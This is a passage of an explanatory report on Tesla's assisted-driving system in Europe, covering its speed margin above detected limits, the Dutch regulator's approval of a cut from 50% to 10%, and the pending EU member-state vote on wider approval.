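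In a 30 km/h zone, a 50% margin permits 45 km/h, at which a car needs 2.25 times the braking distance. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* that a Belgian safety group found the system exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones the group tested in Brussels, averaging 44 km/h. Tesla had studied 708 moments when its cars in Europe were above the detected limit. Excluding slow traffic, the car was no faster than the median of the vehicles around it in 98% of cases. This shows that the car kept pace with traffic, but the result would be the same if the surrounding vehicles were all speeding.

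Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that on 3 November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the margin from 50% to 10%. The permitted speed in a 30 km/h zone is now 33 km/h. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) that the margin also returns to zero each time the car starts and that the other speed functions are off by default. RDW decided that the approval needed no amendment and informed the nine other countries that had recognised it.

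Lowering a fixed margin is much easier to assess than retraining the network. Gouweleeuw and Mostert write that RDW's tasks after approval include considering how software updates affect the exemptions, but they give no criterion for when a retrained network needs new evidence.

### The vote on EU-wide approval

On 15 December 2026, EU member states may vote on Tesla's system in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, which advises the Commission on vehicle approval. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the draft agenda for this meeting is the first to mention a possible vote, after two earlier discussions and two changes of date. On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described the vote only as possible.

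Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 states in favour after Italy's endorsement in November. Finland had recognised the Dutch approval earlier that month, although its agency had raised detailed concerns in June, according to Vimal (2026), in *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*. Germany, the most populous member state, had promised its support if Tesla changed the name and limited the speed margin to 10%, and Tesla has done both. The Commission still wants further safety-related changes before it authorises the approval, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

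A positive vote would affect other manufacturers too. Traficom explains that once the Commission authorises such an exemption, it must adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which takes about two years, and any manufacturer can then use it. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* therefore urges the Commission to make the resulting policy decisions in an open process.
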